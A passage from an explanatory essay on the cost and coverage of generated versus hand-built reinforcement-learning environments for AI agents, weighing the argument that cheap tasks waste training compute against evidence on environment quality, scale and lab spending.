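| 2 | 1,000-fold | $1,200 | $1.20 |
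| 1.5 | 32-fold | $12,000 | $12 |
| 1.1 | 2-fold | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 billion |

At *s* = 1.1, spending the thousandfold saving on more scenarios only halves the uncovered share. A very rich laboratory could then afford 90% coverage, but 99% would take ten billion times as many scenarios as 90%. High coverage is easier to reach when the number of types is finite. If there are only a million types and *s* = 1, building every one costs $200,000 instead of $200 million.

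Generated scenarios are unlikely to meet the condition that each covers a new type. Wang and colleagues produced their 1,000 environments from a list of 100 scenario names. *CrossEnv* (2026) gets 51,566 candidate tasks out of 100 environments by combining existing applications and data. Building the environments takes about 4,000 tokens per candidate, which cost a few cents, not including the cost of turning the candidate into a finished task and checking it. If nine in ten generated scenarios repeat types the developer already has, the thousandfold saving becomes a hundredfold one, which reduces the uncovered share by a factor of 1.6 at *s* = 1.1 and 10 at *s* = 1.5.

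Many generated environments are also faulty. *ReSyn* (2026) generated roughly 800 environments, eight for each of about 100 keywords, and only 418 passed the quality checks. In GUI-GENESIS, 17% of environments failed their own verification, but the team still trained on them to keep the comparison with real applications equal. Discarding half the environments only doubles a price of a few cents each, but an agent can learn the wrong behavior from undetected faults.

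### The case against cheap tasks

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue against saving money on tasks, because training on a task costs more than buying it. They expected a single attempt at a demanding task to take about 500,000 tokens by the summer of 2026. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts, one training run would use $480 of computing power on each task, or $2,400 if the laboratory reused the task in five runs. They argue that spending only $100 on the task would waste that computing power. They predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their company, Mechanize, would also profit from this advice, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

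The $15 is what customers paid to use xAI's model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the income a lab gives up when it uses computing time for training instead of selling it, which is right only if customers would have bought that time. Other estimates vary widely. An essay on Redwood Research's blog suggests $10 to $1,000 per hard software task, and a commenter there thought this was 10 to 100 times too low.

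Their argument weakens the case for cheap generation even if quality makes no difference. A developer pays for both the scenario and the training, and automatic generation reduces only the cost of the scenario. The table shows the effect of replacing $200 tasks with 20-cent ones while keeping the total budget the same.

| Computing cost per task | Scenarios for the same money | Fall in uncovered share at *s* = 2 | At *s* = 1.5 | At *s* = 1.1 |
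|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 21 times as many | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| $480 | 1.4 times as many | 29% | 16% | 3% |
| $2,400 | 1.08 times as many | 8% | 4% | 1% |

Unless computing power per task is very cheap, most of the thousandfold saving disappears.

Some evidence suggests that the quality of training scenarios also matters. Pandya and colleagues trained models in shallow and deep imitations of two websites, where "deep" means that early actions affect what the agent can do later. Success on the real recipe site Allrecipes fell from 80% to 75% after shallow training and rose to 85% after deep training. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, success stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. With a few dozen tasks per site, the five-point drop is only about two tasks, but the 17-point rise is harder to attribute to chance. *Training Needs Trustworthy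 Worlds* (2026) likewise found that agents did better on outside benchmarks after training in verified web environments than in unverified ones.

But both projects also undermine the choice that Erdil and colleagues present between careful human engineering and cheap generation, because high-quality environments may soon be cheap too. In Echoverse, AI agents did nearly all the building and checking. In the other project, verification took an average of 18 minutes per environment, mostly on ordinary processors with calls to a language model.

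Generating large numbers of environments also helps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes more than 45,000 environments made from over 10,000 code repositories. Scores on a standard software benchmark rose steadily each time the number of environments was multiplied. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, environments cost $2.90 to $11.80 each, and adding more remained the best use of money at prices up to about $40 each, if other costs stayed the same.

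An expensive scenario is worth buying if it prepares the agent for enough additional types. Suppose training on a task costs $480, and the task itself costs either 20 cents or $480. The same budget covers about half as many of the expensive tasks, so each would have to cover about twice as many types to break even, whatever the value of *s*. This seems achievable for a well-designed task, but nobody appears to have measured it.

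Spending figures don't settle the question either. Barber and Denain's interviewees later gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, far above the price of generated tasks but mostly below the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues predicted. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. One billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or about 3.7 billion at 27 cents.
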